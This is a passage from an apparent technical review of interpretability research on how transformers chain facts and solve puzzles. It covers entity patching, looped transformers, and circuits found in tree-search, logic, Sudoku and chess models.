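To find out what goes wrong at the second hop, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* first used the logit lens to find where the bridge entity is represented. In "Dallas, state, motto", this would be the vector at "state" after layer 5. The next experiment, called entity patching, tests whether the later layers treat Texas as the same thing wherever it came from:

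1. Run the single fact "Lubbock, state" and save the vector at "state" after layer 5.
2. Run "Dallas, state, motto" and replace the vector at the same place with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model still answers "Friendship".

The vector at "motto" might already have contained "Friendship", so the experimenters also replaced it with one from a question with a different answer. As a control, they replaced the saved vector with random noise, and accuracy dropped.

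Early in training, patching usually destroyed the answer, so the model had no shared representation of Texas. Patches from in-distribution facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions made from such facts. Patches from out-of-distribution facts began to work later, as the model began to answer questions that used those facts as the first hop. Being able to read the bridge entity from the model's activations was a poor predictor of whether patching would work. In the models of Ye and colleagues, the logit lens already identified the bridge entity 92% of the time during memorisation, when patching its vector into another question almost never produced the matching answer.

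The first hop therefore works, and the fault must lie in the layers above. In a single fact such as "Texas, motto", the lower layers can find "Friendship" by themselves, which leaves the upper layers only to pass it on. To test this, the experimenters fitted a linear map from the vector at the relation after each layer to the final vector at the same position:

final vector ≈ W · (vector after layer ℓ)

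For single facts, the linear map from layer 5 fit almost perfectly, so the upper layers did little more than convert a finished answer into the output format. For two-hop questions, the fit at the second relation was much worse. After layer 5, the vector at "motto" doesn't yet contain Texas, so no map from that vector alone could produce the answer, linear or not. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which attributes the worse fit to nonlinear processing.

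Blocking attention is a more direct test. When the experimenters blocked attention from "motto" to "Texas" in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts hardly changed. When they blocked attention from "motto" to "state" in the same layers of a two-hop question, accuracy fell almost to zero. Only the two-hop question requires a lookup in the upper layers, so training on single facts doesn't produce that ability there.

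A fact may therefore have to be available both in the lower layers, for direct questions, and in the upper layers, for use as a second hop. This is consistent with the finding that many edited facts don't carry over to multi-hop questions.

If this is right, tasks that don't need a second copy should be easier. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for instance by age. The model can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, and it did generalise to facts it had seen only on their own.

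*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also reports an attempt to supply the missing copy. The experimenters fed the vectors for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to output the answer, using only single facts. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing. This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the model received no new two-hop examples.

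### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer needs only one copy of a fact because it goes through the same weights again. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* replaced the eight separate layers with four layers used twice. The second pass takes the first pass's output as input, so it can look up the motto of Texas with the same weights that learned the motto as a single fact.

For this to work, the first pass has to produce a representation of Texas that the second pass can use. The experimenters compared the bridge entity's vector after layer 5 with its vector after layer 1 in prompts that name it directly. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one.

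Looped models scored 97% when only the second fact was out-of-distribution and 84% when both were. (An appendix gives only about 60% for the harder case. Deeper looped models did better, so the two figures may come from models of different sizes.) On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the scores were 79% and 66%.

The improvement comes from sharing weights, not from extra depth. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that uses four layers twice with an ordinary model that has eight separate layers. The ordinary model found the bridge entity in out-of-distribution questions but never completed the second hop. Back-patching, which sends a vector from a late layer through earlier layers again, gives an ordinary model a crude version of the same loop.

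Looped models can also answer longer questions if they run for more loops than they did in training. One model trained with eight loops learned questions of up to 16 hops, and with extra loops it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. But as loops were added, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer peaked and then shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Models trained with a varying number of loops were less affected.

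Even with shared weights, a model can't use every newly learned fact straight away. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to models with shared layers that had already learned to chain. The models could soon use a new fact as the first hop, but using one as the second hop took another long period of training or many more examples. Until then, they found the right bridge entity but failed to complete the chain.

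He and colleagues also warn against inferring chaining from the learning curve. In one version of the experiment, they added training questions that used the out-of-distribution facts as second hops but not as first hops. Accuracy on new questions rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but they didn't find the bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens, so the model had apparently learned another route to the answer.

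Adding identity examples to the training data may also help. These teach the model to answer "Texas" when given "Texas", so that the entity has a similar representation as an input and as an answer. *Feature Resemblance (2026)* proves that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning succeeds with such examples and fails without them. But *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge (2025)* finds that standard transformers trained this way tend to reach the answer by a shortcut rather than step by step.

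### More hops need more data

Yao and colleagues measured how the need for training questions grows. In their larger dataset, each entity has 20 relations and the questions start from 100 different people. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts they tried, that led to at least 80% accuracy on new questions:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed when easier questions come first |
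|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20 and the number of training questions needed by about 10. The share of possible questions the model had to see therefore fell from a half to an eighth, so the model was learning something more general than a list of answers.

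The amount of training data needed depends on the number of ways to combine relations, not the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned to answer four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

The last column shows the effect of a curriculum, in which the model learns two-hop questions before longer ones. These figures leave out the easier questions, which add 132,000 examples in the four-hop case. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. With a curriculum, the model first develops the early lookups and then adds later ones in higher layers.

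The exponential growth may not be inherent in the task. Kohli and colleagues also used a curriculum, but with looped models and only 15,000 questions for each number of hops. One model needed more than 1.3 million steps to learn questions of up to four hops, and then reached 19 hops with very little further training. Their dataset was smaller, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that reuses one lookup has less to learn than one that needs a new set of facts at each depth.

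### Formal limits on depth

Yao and colleagues found that two-hop questions needed about three layers and that four-hop questions needed four or five. They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for questions with k hops:

L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

Here d is the width of the residual stream, H is the number of heads per layer, and p is the number of bits used to store each number. The proof works by counting bits. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so information about them can reach the final positions only through the attention heads. The heads can carry at most 4 · L · H · p · d bits to the last four tokens. In the worst case, k relations can combine in so many ways that identifying the combination in the question takes more than k/2 bits.

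The bound has almost no bearing on real questions. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer handling a million hops. The theorem also assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the name in the question. The experiments are much better evidence that a few extra hops need extra layers.

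A more general limit comes from complexity theory. Following one of five cups through a long series of shuffles is a multi-step task in which each shuffle counts as a hop. Computer scientists have shown that a certain type of fixed-depth circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Most believe that such circuits can't solve the cup problem for every number of shuffles, though nobody had proved this when Yao and colleagues wrote. If that is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for series of every length.

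This argument doesn't show how fast the number of layers must grow. With only five cups, a model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so doubling the number of shuffles would add only one round. A model has less scope to pair up stored facts in a chain.

### Feeding hidden states back

Another way to get more depth is to feed a vector from the end of one forward pass into the next pass as if it were a token. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026) studied CODI, a method that does this. CODI trains one network to answer both with and without writing out its steps. The network's activations just before the answer when it writes the steps serve as a training target for when it doesn't. Without written steps, it produces six "thought" vectors before it answers.

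The test was arithmetic rather than recall. The model starts with one number and updates it with each further input:

new state = (old state × input + 1), keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With two or three updates, a three-layer model formed every intermediate state in its thought vectors. The last input took a separate route, directly from the prompt to the answer position. Patching showed that the early thought vectors affected the answer and the later ones did not, although the intermediate state could still be read from the later ones.

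With four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate states were readable. Six thoughts should have left room for at least three, but the model didn't learn to use the extra depth for each step in turn.

The results depended on the choice of 50. If an input is 25, the new state is 26 when the old state is odd and 1 when it is even, so the model can ignore everything else about the earlier steps. With a prime number such as 53, different old states always lead to different new ones unless the input is 0, so the whole history matters. Accuracy fell with prime numbers, and the intermediate states became hard or impossible to read. Apparent step-by-step reasoning may therefore depend on how much information about earlier steps the model can discard.

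### From small models to large ones

The findings from small models explain one puzzling result about a pretrained model fairly well. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama could combine an invented first fact with a real second one, but not two invented facts. Llama had probably seen the real facts used as second hops in its training text, but had not seen the invented ones used that way. Balesni and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that a model may learn to represent an entity well enough to output its name but not in a form it can use for another lookup.

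The same idea could explain why models chain facts through countries so much better than through years. In ordinary text, writers often refer to a country indirectly and then state a fact about it, but they rarely do this with years. This is only a guess, because countries are also better known and easier to reach by shortcuts.

The training conditions are very different, however. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind a well-known set of Wikipedia questions, whereas grokking in the artificial data required about 5.4. To get a high enough ratio from Wikidata, the experimenters had to build their dataset around the 100 best-connected people. Pan and colleagues also report that natural text often has too few connections, although researchers can add artificial two-hop facts. An average can mislead, though, because the ratio must be far higher around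 France than around an obscure village.

Large models also have many more layers, and the same fact appears in many different sentences in their training data, which might give them several usable copies of it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* suggests that pretraining already provides something like identity examples. However, the steep growth in data that Yao and colleagues found persisted when training started from a pretrained GPT-2, and also with a larger GPT-2 of 770 million weights. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for understanding large models.

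The experiments on looped transformers might help explain why GPT-6 Astra handled longer chains than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models probably differ in many ways besides looping. A better test would use an open model with published training text, such as OLMo. Researchers could count how often each fact appears in that text as the second step of a chain, then check whether the count predicts success on two-hop questions, comparing only facts that the model recalls equally well on their own.

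## What has been found inside puzzle solvers

Among puzzle solvers, researchers have come closest to explaining a model's whole method in a small transformer that finds paths in trees.

### Climbing a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each prompt lists the 15 links of a tree with 16 points, then gives a goal at the end of a branch and the starting point at the root. Part of one prompt amounts to this:

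10 → 3, 10 → 14, 3 → 7, 3 → 1, 1 → 15, 15 → 9; goal 9, start 10

The right path is 10 → 3 → 1 → 15 → 9. The first step is the hardest, because the model has to choose between 3 and 14 before it has written anything. Working down from 10 would mean exploring both branches. Working up from 9 never requires a choice, since each point has only one point above it. The trained model works upwards:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the vector at the "15" in "1 → 15" also represents 1. The head also copies the goal, 9, to the last position.
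2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the link that ends in 9 and copies its start, 15.
3. The heads in layers 3, 4 and 5 repeat this and reach 1, 3 and 10.
4. Since 10 is the starting point, the head in layer 6 stops climbing, and the model writes 3.

After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues then tested each part of the explanation. After layer 1, a linear probe could recover the complete link from the vector at its end point with a perfect score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. The score at the link's start point was only 0.19, because that position can't attend to the end point, which comes later.

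To test the climbing, they used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only writes the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point there, however different they are otherwise. The researchers swapped such outputs and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

recovery = (loss after swapping − loss of random guessing) / (normal loss − loss of random guessing)

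Recovery was close to 100% for paths of up to five links, which shows that the proposed role accounts for nearly everything the head contributes. Ordinary patching shows only that a head matters.

The five climbing heads can cover at most five links. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other points in the tree, using positions it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the last position holds the stretch from B to the goal and a comma holds the stretch from A to B, a later head can join them. Replacing the vectors at the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four links, hardly any on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. DeepSeek and Kimi seem to use filler dots in a similar way.

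When even this isn't enough, the model falls back on a rule of thumb. The heads in the last two layers raise the scores of points just below the current one that have further points below them. This is sensible because a point with nothing below it can't lead to a distant goal. The model combines this rule with an exact method, and its 99.7% accuracy doesn't indicate which one produced a given answer.

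Researchers have tested the explanation only on prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. Models trained on related tasks have learned other methods. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the vector for each point stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the reach grows exponentially with the number of layers. The model in *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors.

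The training examples can determine whether a model learns an exact method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that decides which points in a network are connected. They prove that L layers are enough if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart, which is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three. The model learns the exact method from networks within this limit, but networks beyond it lead the model to learn a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. Adding harder examples can therefore make the model worse.

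### Rules and facts in pretrained models

A team from Purdue University and Google Research looked for a reasoning circuit in ordinary language models. In *A Implies B* (2024), they gave Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2 problems like this one:

A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins "A is true". To write that "A", a model has to find the rule about C, find the facts the rule needs, and pick the one that settles the question. On problems with "or", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma wrote correct proofs about 83% of the time and Mistral about 70%. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached 86% on a version that also included "and".

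The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the first word of the proof from "A" to "D", and patched one head at a time. In the smaller Gemma, the heads that mattered fell into four groups:

| Group | What the heads do | Attention of a typical head |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Find the rule about the variable in the question | Over 85% on the "C" in that rule |
| Rule-moving | Copy the result to the last position | About 50% on the variable in the question |
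| Fact-processing | Read the relevant fact | About 60% on the right sentence |
| Decision | Select the first word of the proof | About 80% on the right variable |

The researchers tested whether these heads were enough by keeping 13 of them running on the original prompt and fixing all the others at their outputs from the altered prompt. The model still showed 94% of its normal preference for "A" over "D". With no heads kept, the figure was −100%, a complete switch to "D".

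They also left out one group at a time and concluded that every group was critical. The scores were −97% without the rule-locating heads, −111% without the decision heads and −40% without the rule-moving heads, but 17% without the fact-processing heads. On a scale from −100% to 100%, 17% is more than halfway to the normal answer. This may be because the measure compares "A" with "D", which depends mostly on finding the right rule. It doesn't test the choice between "A" and "B", which requires the facts.

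The MLP layers had little effect, except for the one in the first layer. They matter far more in factual recall, but in these puzzles the prompt supplies every fact, so the model relies mainly on its attention heads.

The researchers call the models "lazy" because most of the circuit becomes active only after the question appears. Their main experiment couldn't have shown anything else, because its two prompts are identical up to the question and patching anything before it does nothing. Further tests, in which they swapped the order of the rules or the truth values of the facts, are better evidence because they also pointed to the expected heads.

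The larger Gemma had the same four groups, but several of its fact-processing heads affected the output directly instead of going through the decision heads, and other heads responded to the words "and" and "or". Three-layer transformers trained only on this puzzle differed much more, so studying them alone would have suggested the wrong mechanism for Gemma. They almost always answered correctly, but they mixed the steps together, and a probe could read part of the answer after the second layer.

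*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found separate stages and specialised heads in four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Its prompts were short and symbolic, with no more than two hops. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search for circuits to deductions that a model writes out over several steps.

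### One cell of a Sudoku

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, May 2026) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on worked solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles. It writes one digit at a time, so each forward pass only has to find the next move.

Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained probes on the vector just after the clues. Probes for the digit in each cell were right at most 80% of the time, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect from the middle layers on. They conclude that the model represents the board in terms of the groups that the rules apply to. Attention heads can still read the individual cells from the clues at their own positions, so the last position doesn't need a complete copy.

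Take an empty cell in row 4, column 7, with these digits already around it:

| Group | Digits present |
|---|---|
| Row 4 | 1, 5, 8 |
| Column 7 | 2, 6, 9 |
| The cell's 3×3 box | 3, 4, 8 |

If 7 is the only digit that does not appear in a Sudoku cell's row, column or box, it must go in that cell. Sudoku players call this a naked single. In the middle layers, certain attention heads attend to particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits that are already there and raise the scores of the rest. In this example, they would lower the score of every digit except 7. Across more than a million naked singles, the right digit already had the highest score for its cell 98.77% of the time before the final MLP layer.

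That final layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single possible digit. They cover all 81 cells, with two neurons for ten of them. Oddly, each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, so it can't be choosing the digit. It makes the model choose this cell over the others, as these invented scores show:

| Possible move | Before | Neuron adds | After |
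|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in row 4, column 7 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 3 in row 4, column 7 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| A guess in a cell with two possible digits | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If these were the only moves, the neuron would raise the probability of the correct 7 from 12% to 99%. Without the neuron, the model would probably guess in the other cell.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. Setting the neurons for the chosen cell to their average activation lowered the logit of the right move by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other naked single rose slightly. (They also report that each neuron adds 3.00 to the logits. This is probably the effect per unit of activation, given how much more the logit fell when they removed the neurons.)

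This account of what the neurons do is convincing, but they may have formed because of the training examples. The program that produced the worked solutions always filled in naked singles first, and the neurons reproduce that order. The circuit also doesn't explain how the model handles cells that need a subtler deduction or a guess.

The evidence that the model uses its row, column and box directions is weaker than it looks. The researchers altered the three directions for a digit to make it appear that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, this lowered the logit of the correct move by about 25 and changed the model's first choice in more than 99% of cases. But the same change in the earliest layers, before the probes become reliable, lowered the logit by 9 to 15 and changed the first choice at least 95% of the time. Some of the effect must come from disturbing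 the model's activations at all, and random changes of the same size would show how much.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another kind of solver, revises its whole solution over repeated passes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read task information from the model, but a control showed that removing the probe directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Researchers disagree about how the model solves puzzles. The same paper describes a gradual refinement that takes account of the puzzle's rules, while *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that most intermediate passes made no real progress and compares the process to guessing.

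### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built to win games, so it is a less artificial test case than the small puzzle models. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search to see whether it represents future moves within one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares.

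In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information at h4, although the knight never goes there.

The researchers kept 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. For each, they changed one detail of the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, then patched one square at a time. Patching the destination of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

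One attention head often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting only the attention weight between these two destinations to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, often because White had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

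Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they couldn't see what happens when look-ahead works and the network still plays the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a version of the logit lens to find 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could still predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

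In the forgotten puzzles, the right move was usually forcing, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Leela played a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions, so they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The push toward aggressive play probably did more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making Leela more aggressive should help even where look-ahead had found nothing. The last layer's caution is not simply a fault, since adding that layer raised Leela's rating from 1670 to 2268 in games between versions of the network that stop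 at different layers.

The training goal doesn't explain the mistakes either. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave 93% of its weight to the right move. The network had apparently learned to favor safe moves, which works in most positions but fails in these rare ones.

Researchers have described planning in more detail in a network that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network is recurrent, not a transformer, and updates a grid of activations several times before each move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of activations for pushing a box up, down, left or right from each square. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and removes routes that meet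 an obstacle. Erasing the stored plans at each step reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing other stored information reduced it by 10.5 points.

### Do recall and reasoning use separate parts?

Fartale and colleagues, who used the Chickasaw puzzles described earlier, claim that early and middle layers mainly support recall, while deeper layers support reasoning. Their main experiment disabled the components they had linked to each ability:

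| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random control | −2% | −2% |

This result supports the claim because general damage would have lowered both scores, and removing random components did not have the same effect.

With only 30 prompts of each kind, however, each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a 15-point fall means a difference of four or five answers. A change of 2% is less than one answer, so the figures can't be simple counts from a single run.

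According to the description of the experiments, all the analysis used one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The abstract reports the same pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the pattern holds in other models.

The paper's table of specialised layers doesn't fit the claim about depth. It lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, but layers 1 and 2 are at the very start of the 28-layer model. The layers listed for recall include 17, 19 and 25, which are in the range the text assigns to reasoning.

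Prompt format could also explain why 74% of attention heads behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt, since the question about Paris contains its own answer and is longer than its recall counterpart. A fairer test would use several hundred prompts matched in length, choose the components using half of them, and test those components on the other half.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide better evidence of a partial separation. They divided the MLP weights of OLMo 2 7B into components that each read one direction of the input and write one direction of the output. They then estimated how sensitive the model's predictions are to each component, averaged over a large sample of text:

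curvature ≈ (average squared activation along the input direction) × (average squared gradient along the output direction)

A component that many passages use gets a high average. Suppose one component has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 passages, while another has a curvature of 100 in one passage and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second looks unimportant even though one passage depends on it heavily. Merullo and colleagues removed the components with the lowest averages from three late layers and measured how much of its original performance the model kept:

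| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model kept its ability in logic but got worse at recall, as a separation between reasoning and recall would predict. But it got even worse at mathematics, which is usually counted as reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The results fit a division between widely used and narrowly used weights better than one between reasoning and recall.

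Experiments that remove whole layers give less precise evidence. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that removing deep layers immediately harmed performance on mathematical word problems, while performance on knowledge questions held up better. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on a retrieval task by as much as 0.8. But every later layer depends on those early ones, so the drop doesn't show that the early layers specialise in retrieval.

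Another proposal looks at activations instead of layers. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one direction controls whether a model reasons or recalls. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate reasoning questions from recall questions, but examines whether that direction stays the same as training continues. Even a stable direction might only mark which kind of question the model has received, and the same components could still answer both kinds.

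### What puzzles delivered

Supporters of studying puzzles hoped they would allow a complete analysis, and work on the tree model has come closest. Causal scrubbing explained that model's behaviour on paths of up to five links more fully than any of the studies of factual recall explains a model's behaviour. Knowing the steps of the right answer in advance gave researchers a hypothesis to test, but it helped less than supporters expected because researchers still had to find out what the model did. The tree model writes its path from the root but finds it by working backwards from the goal, and models trained on similar puzzles use other methods.

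Puzzles were also meant to rule out memorised answers. Testing on new trees and grids largely does this, but models can still use shortcuts. The tree model falls back on a guess, and a model trained on networks too large for its depth learns to count links.

Carrying these findings over to language models has proved harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that most detailed circuit analyses come from small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. The logic study offers the most direct comparison because it used the same puzzle with three-layer models and with Gemma, and the three-layer models worked differently. For that reason, the four groups of heads found in Gemma are probably a better guide to language models, although the explanation is less complete.

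Panchal's plan to detect and correct faulty reasoning in the activations has a partial precedent in chess. When pushed away from caution, Leela newly solved 519 of the 10,000 general puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A useful correction method would need a way to identify which positions need the push.
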